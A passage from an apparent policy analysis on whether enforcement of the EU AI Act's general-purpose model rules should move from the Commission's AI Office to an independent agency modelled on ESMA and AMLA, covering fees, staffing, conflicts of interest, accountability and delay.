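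Lawmakers could leave such orders to the Commission and give the agency everything else. This would be easier to defend in court, but foreign governments could still lobby the Commission in the most serious cases.

Bruegel's other legal argument relies on the precedent of the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which lawmakers created in 2024 with powers to issue binding decisions and fines. This precedent shows what lawmakers think the Treaties allow, but the Court could still disagree.

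### The agencies it would copy

Bruegel models its proposal on two financial regulators. One of them, ESMA, directly supervises credit rating agencies, among others. An independent officer investigates each case, and the heads of national regulators decide on infringements and fines. This protects cases from the Commission, but less so from national interests.

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority is closer to what Bruegel wants. It will directly supervise 40 large financial groups, and a chair and five full-time independent members will decide on penalties. The Commission proposes candidates for chair, the European Parliament examines them, and the Council of member governments appoints one. The Council can dismiss the chair only on narrow grounds, like those that protect the heads of data protection authorities.

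Both agencies charge fees to the companies they supervise, so politicians can't easily cut their funding. The AI Act sets no fee for model providers. The DSA's fee would be a poor one to copy because it is capped at 0.05% of a platform's worldwide net income, so a developer that made no profit would pay nothing, however dangerous its models were. AMLA bases its fees on a bank's size and risk, which would suit AI better.

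Zenner and Koomen would use much of the AMLA model for AI too. They would convert an existing agency, which manages health and digital funding programmes, to avoid the objection that the EU doesn't need another one. The agency's board would decide on fines, and the law would set a deadline for each stage of a case. Outside advisers would have to disclose past work for the companies concerned and wait before advising on a former client. These disclosure and waiting rules would be stricter than the Commission's rules for the evaluators it hires.

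The Commission would still decide which models count as posing systemic risk. Zenner and Koomen think this keeps policy separate from enforcement, but it also means the US government could lobby the Commission over those decisions. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training leaves less room for such lobbying.

### Two jobs and a small staff

The AI Office also has the task of promoting AI, which gives it a reason to be lenient with developers even without foreign pressure. In June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, to advise it on getting European industry to adopt AI faster, according to Euronews. Benifei and 40 other members of the European Parliament asked for his declaration of interests and an assessment of possible conflicts. Snabe has no role in supervising developers, but companies that want the newest models quickly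 are unlikely to welcome a case that delays a European release. The agency Zenner and Koomen propose would not have to promote AI.

Since 2 August, the 2026 amendments have given the office many finished AI systems to supervise as well as the models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts. The new work could take staff away from supervising the most capable models, because complaints about a popular chatbot are more frequent and visible than signs that a model can help attackers.

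The office has few people to spare. In a reply to the European Parliament reported by Agence Europe in June, Commissioner Virkkunen said the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. The commonly cited figure of 36 people evaluating the most advanced models probably leaves out some members of that unit. On 18 May, five members of the European Parliament, including Benifei and Voss, warned the Commission that the office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", The Next Web reported.

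Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Zenner and Koomen get a similar number, 140, by applying AMLA's ratio of ten staff per supervised company to about 10 to 14 companies, although these staff would also handle some data protection work. The AI Office has 36 evaluators, or about three per company.

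The office's contracts make it hard to keep staff. Farrell, who works for Pour Demain, says the Commission renews the contracts of the office's technology specialists yearly, for at most six years. Because their jobs will end, these specialists have to think about their next one, and AI developers are among the obvious employers. In April 2026 the post of lead scientific adviser was also still vacant, more than a year after the Commission advertised it.

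Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from 2025, puts the office's budget at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million UK AISI started with. The comparison is rough because the two sums may cover different periods. At least two of the office's staff left for UK AISI in 2025.

Moving the same people into an agency would not fix the AI Office's staff shortage. Fees, permanent contracts and more posts would help, and the Commission could seek all three without giving up its powers. Of the Office's problems, the shortage is therefore the weakest argument for an agency.

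### Accountability, expertise and delay

The main objection in principle is that an independent agency could make bad decisions that no one could correct. Bruegel describes ESMA and AMLA as legally accountable only to the Court. The parliamentary checks that satisfied the judges in the German data protection case are better suited to reviewing an agency's general performance than a single unpopular decision. Zenner and Koomen would add hearings and an oversight board, but they admit that some constitutional tension would remain.

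Supporters of independence answer that distance from voters is useful when a decision benefits the public at the expense of a powerful group. Politicians can also let an agency take the blame, which makes it easier to fine a popular company but could let the Commission escape responsibility for an agency it had underfunded.

Moving enforcement to an agency would only partly remove the temptation to trade enforcement for access. The agency would not be negotiating for ENISA to use Mythos or buying models for European governments, so a company could offer it less. But it would still want to see models before release and talk to engineers informally, and the law may not let it demand either. A lenient agency could therefore make the same bargain as a lenient Commission. Fixed terms and separate funding protect officials from political pressure, but they do not stop officials from wanting a developer's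 help.

Delay is the strongest practical objection. AMLA will need about four years to become fully operational, and Bruegel expects a DSA agency to need three or four. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028, and to consider by August 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency. If lawmakers waited for the second review and then took two years to pass a law, a new agency might not be fully operational until about 2035. Zenner and Koomen want to move faster by including the agency in the EU's budget for 2028–2034. National governments would have to agree, and Bertuzzi notes that they have been reluctant to give up powers or pay for a new body.

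The Commission will therefore decide the first cases against AI developers. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) suggests a quicker step, putting lawmaking, enforcement and industrial strategy in separate teams inside the Commission. Zenner and Koomen point out that a digital agency would regulate some members of CERRE, a Brussels think tank. CERRE may therefore have an interest in a mild solution. Separate teams would still answer to the same commissioners and to von der Leyen, who reportedly intervened over Google. But the Commission could make this change within months, and it would at least keep the officials who promote AI away from cases involving its developers.
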